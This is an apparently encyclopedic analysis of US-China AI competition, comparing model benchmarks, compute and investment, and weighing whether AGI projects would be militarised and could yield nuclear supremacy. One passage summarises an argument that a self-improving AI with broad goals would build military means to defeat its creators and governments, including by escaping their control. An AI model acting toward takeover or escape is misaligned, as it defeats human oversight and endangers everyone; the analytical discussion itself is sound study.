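# US-China Competition for AI Leadership and the Militarisation of AGI Projects

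## The two countries, the companies and the terms of the dispute

The United States and China produce most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat leadership in it as a matter of national power. The two countries compete in research, chips, data centres, consumer products and weapons. Much of the debate about where this competition is heading concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of system that would match people across most intellectual work. Some analysts argue that any project in either country that comes close to building AGI will end up serving military purposes. Their argument depends partly on who builds the leading systems and how close the competition is.

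### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary slightly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, defines AGI as the ability to replace human cognitive labour, which ties the term to employment. No agreed test exists, so two informed people can disagree about whether the same system qualifies. Governments face a further difficulty, according to CNAS, because AGI may not arrive at one identifiable moment and outsiders may be unable to observe its arrival.

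Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, though since autumn 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest available at a given date. Compute is the processing power, mainly from advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models.

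Training sets a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and offer access only through interfaces they control, while developers of open-weight models publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are published, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its users, and those users can remove its safeguards.

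### The companies

Companies, not ministries, build the leading systems in both countries. Industry produced over 90% of notable models worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The same survey counts 50 notable American models that year and 30 Chinese ones, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports. The main developers are these:

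| Country | Developer | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI | GPT |
| United States | Anthropic | Claude |
| United States | Google | Gemini |
| United States | Meta | Muse |
| United States | xAI | Grok |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen |
| China | Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai | GLM |
| China | ByteDance | Doubao |
| China | Tencent | Hy |
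| China | Baidu | Ernie |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax |

Frontier AI development is more concentrated in the United States than in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese companies compete hard with one another and make money in different ways. According to The Cipher Brief, Zhipu earns over 60% of its revenue from deploying models for businesses, while MiniMax earns roughly 70% from selling access to customers abroad. Alibaba published Qwen's weights to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek published its own to attract researchers. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models in China and expects that the price war could keep the industry unprofitable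 until 2030.

The Cipher Brief article treats this as evidence against the common view that the state directs a single effort. It is fair evidence about how the companies make money, but weaker evidence about their military role, since a company can compete for consumers and still sell to an army.

### How far apart the models are

The widest gap appears on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score that an independent testing company compiles from several benchmarks. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026), reports these figures, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits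 Cyber Model* gives the same score for Fable 5.2. The contest had looked much closer in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026), using an older version of the index, placed Kimi K3 within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task.

Much of that change comes from the test, which Artificial Analysis rebuilt at the end of October. Qi notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. New American models widened the gap further in November. Qi still defends the new test, arguing that a model's value now lies in difficult coding, long stretches of independent work and hard scientific problems, and that older benchmarks may have hidden a real difference in these areas.

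The published method supports his description of what the index rewards. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which covers version 5.0.1, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In the largest knowledge-work test, a model works through tasks from business projects that span several weeks, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. The results still call for caution, because the suite is mainly in English and the models that judge that test all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies at the top of the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to reduce favouritism towards any one model family, but the judges could still share an American bias. Such a bias is unlikely to explain all 18 points, because at least 40% of the score comes from test suites and other automatic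 checks that don't use a model as judge.

Stanford HAI came to nearly the opposite conclusion in its April 2026 survey, writing that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It reported that DeepSeek-R1 had briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. The gap is measured in Arena scores (Rogelberg, 2026). On the Arena website, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

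A percentage of an Elo rating means little. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the ranking and the predicted votes would stay the same while the percentage gap shrank. The difference in points is what counts. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking on a Chinese news portal, put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, 22nd with 1488. By the standard Elo formula,

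P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56,

so users would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. Those 39 points also come to about 2.6% of the rating, which suggests that the distance on Arena has hardly moved since Stanford HAI measured it in March.

The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the measure. They are 18 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. On Arena they score 1503 and 1482, a 21-point Elo difference that means users would choose the American model only about 53 times in 100. Users can barely tell the two apart on everyday questions, but a long engineering task shows a clear difference. 凤凰网 cautions that Arena measures users' preferences, not absolute ability.

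Results also vary by field. Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

LiveBench, another set of benchmark tests, also showed a narrow gap shortly before Artificial Analysis changed its index. Mint reported in early October that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But with both scores above 80 out of 100, a stronger model has little room to pull ahead. Stanford HAI warns that models are similarly close to the maximum on many benchmarks across the field. For a dispute about AGI, Artificial Analysis's harder index is probably the better guide, because long independent work is closer to what the term means than a preference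 between two short answers. However, a single company chose the index's tests and weights, and the rebuilt version is only weeks old.

### Months behind, and behind whom

The distance can also be measured as the number of months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the older American model it matches. AISI did this for cyber skills in July 2026 with two leading Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded novices to problems that need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, five months older.

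AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than both GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then. From the short tasks and GLM-5.2's network result, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also warns that the estimate does not extend to skills other than cyber.

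The Chinese models were cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Measuring the lag in months can understate the difference in ability. The Chinese models in AISI's test had caught up with American models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026 two newer American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

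Broader tests show the same thing. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. It puts the average difference in score at 8 points, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months. The Cipher Brief's article gives a shorter lag for China, two to three months, but cites no measurement.

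AISI and Epoch AI both compare open models with closed ones, and press reports often present the open-weight lag as China's lag behind the United States. This is a rough approximation, based on the fact that the strongest open models of mid-2026 were Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. But ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, and the American company Thinking Machines publishes weights. If a Chinese company has a closed model better than any open Chinese model, China trails by less than the open-weight lag. If an American company takes the lead in open models, the open-weight lag could shrink without Chinese developers gaining any ground. Developers in either country may also withhold stronger systems from general release, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to approved security customers.

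AISI measured the open-weight lag for a reason that had little to do with national rivalry. It wanted to know how long defenders have before anyone, in any country, can run today's best cyber tools without the safeguards.

### Money and compute

American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's in 2025, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI. It adds that the Chinese figure probably understates total spending because it excludes government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state invests in favoured industries. The ratio of total spending is therefore likely to be smaller, but it can't be calculated from the private figures alone.

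The United States also leads in compute, though the size of its lead is harder to measure than the sums invested. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count treats a small server hall the same as a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts, so it does not measure each country's share of the world's AI chips. A data centre's location also does not determine who uses it, since a Chinese company can rent capacity abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules that restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to the Chinese state media outlet Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

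The United States and China both depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. American export controls limit which of those chips Chinese companies may buy. Any delay this causes matters because the computing power behind AI models is growing quickly. Stanford HAI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate a country one year behind would have less than a third of the leader's computing power. Lea, at Bloomberg Intelligence, argues that Chinese researchers have partly made up for the limits by adapting their models to the hardware available in China.

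### Chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
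- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi agree a one-year trade truce in South Korea and postpone new export controls on rare earths and semiconductors, as the Greek outlet Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, instruct their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington, the second of their three meetings of the year listed in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
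- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department issues its rules on remote access to advanced chips.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

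## The claim that every AGI project would be militarised

An AGI project is an organised effort whose stated or evident aim is to build AGI, whoever owns it. The strongest claim about militarisation is that the United States or China will turn every such project into a tool of military supremacy, and that nobody can prevent it. A much weaker claim, that both countries' armed forces will use the best models they can get, would surprise few people. People who talk about the militarisation of AGI may mean either of these or something in between, and each version needs different evidence.

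### What the claim can mean

The claim may cover every AGI project, only the leading ones or just some, and it may describe militarisation as inevitable or as likely. The word "militarisation" can refer to a research grant as well as a weapons programme, so the working scale below runs from the loosest military tie to the closest. Its examples of research funding and tailored work come from Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020).

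1. Research funding: A military agency pays for research, sometimes with no particular use in mind. American military agencies have funded academic projects such as ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. Purchase of a commercial product: The armed forces buy what any customer can buy. An army that takes out ordinary chatbot subscriptions for its office staff is at this level.
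3. Tailored models or access on the state's terms: The developer adapts its system to military work, or gives the armed forces access that other customers don't get. Cycorp, a Texan company whose Cyc project dates from 1984, has worked for US defence agencies on terrorism analysis, among other subjects.
4. State direction: The government decides what the project builds and who may use it, even if private companies still own it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the US government could work this way. He does so in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024).
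5. A project run chiefly for military supremacy: The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the historical model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI research, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a new "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI.

The biggest step on this scale is from level 3 to level 4. A developer that sells tailored models (level 3) can still turn down the next contract, but one under state direction (level 4) no longer decides who uses its system or for what.

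The claim has 30 possible readings, given three answers to "which projects?", five levels of militarisation and two degrees of certainty. Evidence for one reading can be useless for another. For example, a Pentagon grant to a university shows that some project has a military tie, but gives no reason to expect the government to take over Google's AI research.

A state could also build a military AGI and leave commercial projects alone. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, distinguishes commercial systems for the general public ("low AGI") from secret systems that states develop for defence and intelligence ("high AGI"). He argues that state programmes can take ideas from commercial ones by hiring their staff, reverse-engineering their products or spying on them. A company's methods could then end up in a weapon without the company dealing with the armed forces. Max classifies the systems but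 doesn't provide evidence that the two kinds are developing separately. If armed forces adapt commercial models, much of the separation disappears.

### The strongest published versions

Aschenbrenner's essay is probably the best-known prediction of state control. Fortune (2025) compares its purpose to that of the "Long Telegram", in which the American diplomat George Kennan tried to warn the American elite about the Soviet threat. Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects scientists, executives and officials to become convinced that AGI is close, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spying, much as scientists gradually accepted that an atomic bomb was possible. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from Chinese intelligence and that no chief executive should command such a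 powerful weapon, so he expects the government to step in at that point.

He uses the word "inevitable" in the heading "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not", which refers to one American effort that the leading laboratories would join more or less voluntarily. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation, and compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The word "dozens" in the chapter refers to rogue states that could acquire superintelligence if private companies built it without better security. He also expects private companies to return to civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, as Boeing did when it used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner.

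His main evidence is that the American government responded late, but then very quickly, to both the atomic bomb and Covid-19. A large response came in both cases, so they can't show how often governments fail to respond to a warning. His forecast runs to 2028, and it is not yet clear whether it is right.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that military AI will "almost inevitably arise during an AI world takeover". They reason that an AI whose goals affected the whole Earth would face opponents, including its creators, governments and other AIs, and would need the means to defeat them. It would therefore militarise even if its original aim were benevolent. By militarisation they mean creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with strategies for winning. They call this a convergent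 goal because, like acquiring resources, it helps with almost any final aim, so very different systems would all adopt it.

This conclusion applies only to an AI that has very broad goals and can pursue them independently. Such a system might treat its own government as an enemy, so the Pentagon or China's People's Liberation Army would not necessarily control it.

Turchin and Denkenberger also give an argument that applies more directly to states. An AI that has its developers' help can improve itself faster than one that has to fight them to escape. They expect this advantage to go to the owners most interested in power over the outside world, probably armed forces. They add that government agencies may seize civilian research once its military value becomes clear. Their argument that military projects win by outrunning civilian ones gives a reason to expect a few dominant military projects,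 but little reason to expect every civilian project to become military.

Others reach a similar concern through international relations theory. Offensive realism holds that great powers seek as much power as they can because no higher authority can guarantee their safety. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, sees a "strong likelihood that AI will be used for war". This is much weaker than "inevitable", and it concerns AI in general, so a single military use of AI would make it true.

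### The argument in four premises

The case for militarisation is easier to examine as an explicit argument:

1. AGI would give the state that holds it a great military advantage.
2. Both governments believe this and act on it.
3. Governments can obtain or control what the projects build.
4. Rivalry leaves neither government free to abstain.

From these premises, it follows that at least one important project in each country will probably serve military purposes.

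How far a government would go depends partly on the kind of military advantage AGI offers. If AGI were merely useful to soldiers and military planners, the armed forces could buy it like any other software. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes superintelligence as a technology that "could provide an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it. An advantage that large would be a reason for the state to direct a project, or for the project to be run chiefly for military supremacy. But this would apply only to projects with a chance of building superintelligence first, since a government gains little by taking over a laboratory far behind the leaders.

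In a note on a book about AGI, the Peace Research Institute Oslo quotes the foreign-policy writer Mark Leonard, who objects that "AI will get commodified", so reaching AGI first would bring no lasting advantage. If he is right, the case for a new Manhattan Project is weaker, but armies would be more likely to buy AI because any of them could afford a good model. American and Chinese models differ little on everyday questions, which gives his view some support, but the larger gaps on long engineering tasks count against it.

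*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers a related dispute over whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spread them, the state with the best AGI would gain less of an advantage over its rival, but its government could still want a military project to defend against everyone else.

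This premise concerns what governments believe, so it matters less whether AGI would really bring military supremacy. A government that wrongly expects AGI to win wars will still spend money on it. But officials' beliefs about AGI are hard to judge because they often talk about "AI" without saying which kind they mean. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Turchin and Denkenberger take this as a clear reference to the military power of AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues believe that Putin's remarks that year, like China's national AI plan, referred mainly to narrow AI, which handles only particular kinds of task. The second reading seems safer, because an interest in drones or image recognition doesn't require any belief in AGI. General enthusiasm for AI is therefore a reason to predict research grants and purchases, but predicting state-run AGI projects requires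 evidence that leaders take AGI itself seriously. Even with that evidence, such projects would be likely at most, since governments and their views change.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, any army can download and use them without asking, but this doesn't militarise the project itself. A government that wants to buy AGI needs a willing seller. To direct a project, it needs legal powers or a great deal of money, and usually a developer on its own territory. Fitzgerald and colleagues list an Icelandic project, AERA, that openly rejects military connections, and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium whose EU funding restricted it to civil purposes. Neither Washington nor Beijing could simply order these projects to build weapons. The claim is stronger for the leading developers, because most of them are American or Chinese companies.

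*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) supports the premise about rivalry. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make a rival less safe and provoke a response. Rosato argues that great powers always face this dilemma and that it "almost invariably" leads them to compete for the means to security. He rejects offence-defence theory, according to which the pressure to compete is weaker when defending is easier than attacking. If Rosato is right and both governments see AGI as a means to security, each will probably want a military AGI effort.

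However, the US and China could compete with only one militarised AGI project each. Competition might even reduce the number of projects, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, where the leading laboratories merge. The claim that every project would be militarised therefore needs a further premise, such as that each government can and will make every developer on its territory help its armed forces.

"Inevitable" is also a much stronger conclusion than these premises allow. Suppose that each of the four had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true. The chance that all four were true would be

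0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The figures are only illustrative, and 41% is not the probability of militarisation. A company may sell to an army just for the revenue, so military ties can arise even if the argument fails. But anyone who uses this argument to claim that militarisation is inevitable needs to be certain of every premise.

### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, has made two systematic attempts to count AGI projects and record their military ties. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. Three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, and the number of active projects probably grew only slightly. The 2020 team added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing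 site GitHub and suggestions from readers, which produced 26 of the 39 projects new to the survey. Using this wider search, the team also found that 70 projects had been active in 2017.

Both surveys used keyword searches and public material, including research papers, project websites and press articles. In 2020 the team counted a project as active if it found any update from the previous three years, even a blog post. It recorded each project's institution type, country, size, stated goals, safety work and military connections, and whether the project published its code. The team left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI.

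Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded a "yes" for military connections if they could identify any link, even a grant for work unrelated to AGI, but a "no" generally required a statement that the project didn't work with armed forces. They recorded nine projects as "yes", two as "no" and 61 as undetermined. The known links covered 12.5% of the projects, but the true share could have been as high as 97% if all 61 undetermined projects had military links that the team missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues think that many of the 61 probably had none.

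Of the nine projects with known military ties, five were American academic projects funded by agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, both only after 2017. The other two were Cyc and the University of Michigan's Soar, which had a spin-off company that advertised mainly tactical military uses. No project in the survey stated military advantage as its goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they accepted that a government might keep such a programme secret.

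The closest thing to a military AGI laboratory in the data was in Singapore, not the United States or China. The 2017 survey included a project run by Singapore's main defence research agency, but by 2020 the project's leader had left and it appeared inactive.

The 2020 survey found 32 projects based in the United States and five in China. American organisations took part in six of the nine projects that had a Chinese leader or partner, which suggested more cooperation than competition. These figures predate the American chip controls of 2022, so they are a poor guide to relations now. The Chinese projects in the 2017 survey were all small, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute noted in its summary that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

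The surveys had other limitations. The researchers searched mainly in English, which probably made Chinese projects harder to find, and they treated their totals as minimums. The field has also changed a great deal since 2020. Of the 13 main developers in the two countries today, only five appear among the 72 projects in any form: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not exist in 2020.

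Even a perfect count of militarised projects would be a poor measure of how much AGI development was under military control. The 72 projects included teams of five people or fewer as well as DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Projects differ even more in computing power, because only a few companies can afford enough of it to train a frontier model. Suppose that five of the 72 projects had 90% of the computing power. If a government took control of those five, only 7% of the projects would be under state direction. If instead those five refused military grants and the other 67 accepted them, 93% of the projects would have military ties, but they would have only 10% of the computing power.

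The same problem affects estimates of how close a race would be. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams finished at random times over a year, the first would beat the second by about eight hours. The calculation assumes every team has the same chance, and they admit that most of the world's AI teams aren't trying to build AGI.

The four largest projects in 2020, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate the brain. None of them was among the nine projects with known military links. OpenAI has since taken on work for the Pentagon, which probably matters more to the military balance than anything the smallest projects on the list could do.

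## Whether AGI would give one state military supremacy

The case for militarisation assumes that AGI would give the state that holds it a great military advantage. The size of that advantage matters as much as its existence. No state has yet used AGI in a war, so the evidence comes from engineering arguments and earlier technological leads.

### A useful edge, supremacy and world domination

Technological supremacy is a lead large enough to give one state lasting superiority over its rivals. A smaller edge makes an army better at what it already does, such as repairing aircraft or sorting satellite images, and a rival can offset it with more soldiers or different weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to mean a lead on the scale of supremacy when he writes of "robust military superiority". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* contrasts his phrase with a stronger one,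 "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination".

Disarming one rival would not be enough for military supremacy. By the standard Pimpale uses in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have to incapacitate every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If the United States could disarm China, it would still face Russia, and if China could disarm the United States, it would still have Russia and India on its borders.

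### From a lead in AI to a lead in weapons

Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes weeks, a project a few months ahead could complete it before the next project begins it. If it takes decades, several projects would probably advance together.

In the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in less than a year. He thinks none of the bottlenecks he considers, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, would definitively slow the process. In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he expects the resulting superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in under a decade, enough for the leading state to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival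 could retaliate.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar rate for technology in general. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. However, their expertise in AI doesn't necessarily extend to building submarines or missiles.

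A simple calculation shows how long a lead would need to be. Suppose the leader's weapons research runs *s* times faster than normal, and its rival makes the same jump *L* years later. The gap between them would then be

gap = (s − 1) × L.

A century of progress in ten years means *s* = 10, so a two-year lead would produce a gap of 18 years and a one-year lead a gap of nine. The lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for Chinese open-weight models in cyber skills would produce a gap of only three to five years. For that lag to produce a 20-year gap, weapons research would have to run at 35 to 61 times its normal speed. The lag in AGI research may differ substantially from the lag in cyber skills, and the calculation assumes that the rival steals nothing.

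Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could still be enough for military supremacy if AI improves very quickly. The first superintelligent systems might disable older armed forces by hacking, or threaten enemy leaders with small drone swarms, before the leading country had re-equipped its own army. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes another possibility, in which AI's abilities remain uneven and its progress reaches limits, at least for a while. A narrow lead would then matter much less, and a country might gain more from adopting AI widely than from spending without limit on the most advanced systems.

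### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's main military example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in equipment such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of these was a miraculous invention, and he argues that superintelligence could give a state a similar advantage without one.

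The military scholar Stephen Biddle gives more weight to skill. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), he argues that advanced weapons let well-trained American forces exploit Iraqi mistakes, and would have achieved less against a more skilful army. This weakens the Gulf War comparison if people operate the new weapons, but less so if a superintelligence also operates them.

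The coalition's weapons also took a long time to arrive in large numbers. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, dates the introduction of laser-guided bombs to the end of the Vietnam War and their wider build-up to the 1970s and 1980s. Nearly two decades passed between their introduction and the coalition's victory in 1991. AI might shorten that delay, but the Gulf War offers no evidence of how much.

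Victory in the Gulf War gave the United States something like technological supremacy for a time. War on the Rocks argues that American dominance in conventional war, together with the collapse of the Soviet Union, gave the country unprecedented freedom of action. The National Interest's *The War America's Enemies Study That Changed Everything* recounts how potential adversaries then studied American weapons and narrowed the gap. The comparison with AGI is weakest on nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

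### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

China and the United States could each retaliate after an attack by destroying the other's cities. Strategists call this ability a secure second strike. To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists what the attacker must do simultaneously. It must act before the victim can launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect an attack. It must also destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

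A submarine can carry hundreds of warheads and is very hard to find. Pimpale suggests searching from space. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and in any weather, can detect the wake of a moving submarine in some conditions. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find a stationary one down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods reveal a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

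An AI could help design this equipment and interpret the signals, but the state would still have to build and launch a dense constellation of satellites, produce enough underwater drones and keep weapons within minutes of every target. Pimpale expects the first satellite of an American radar constellation to launch in 2028. A project this large would be hard to hide, which would give a rival time to respond.

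The same radar satellites could track mobile launchers on land. China and Russia have these launchers, while the United States, Britain and France don't, so tracking them would help an American attacker more than a Chinese one.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a detailed case against such a strike succeeding in the Perry World House and RAND collection. He expects the defender to hide its weapons and deploy decoys, which can make the attacker's search arbitrarily harder. A commander could also choose routes by tossing a coin, which an AI can't predict without information about the toss. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy vessels. The lakes would offer less protection against satellites, though.

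### Missile defence

Even a nearly perfect missile shield could let some enemy weapons through. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. He imagines robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. However, about three missiles got through in the Iranian attack, and three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

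Pimpale considers a system of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, similar to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan that proved too expensive. His case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar of the other side's weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, defence would become cheaper than attack.

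That reduction is a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the two weapons equally expensive. Even that forecast may be optimistic, judging by the accounts of the two space-launch companies he uses as evidence. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of their spending, and production makes up the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made all research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale argues that production also includes a good deal of office work, and that some components cost far more than their materials. Both points support his forecast, but a tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80%.

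Fearon adds that a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a ballistic missile. It could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities or leave underwater vehicles near ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that travels beneath any missile shield, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defence. Missiles that change course unpredictably would also make interception harder.

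### Cyberattack on command systems

Cyberattack is the quickest way to turn a capable model into a weapon because it requires no new factories. But the attacker still needs access to the target, and nuclear forces keep many of their systems air-gapped, or physically separate from outside networks. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* finds no reliable way for an AGI to cross this gap.

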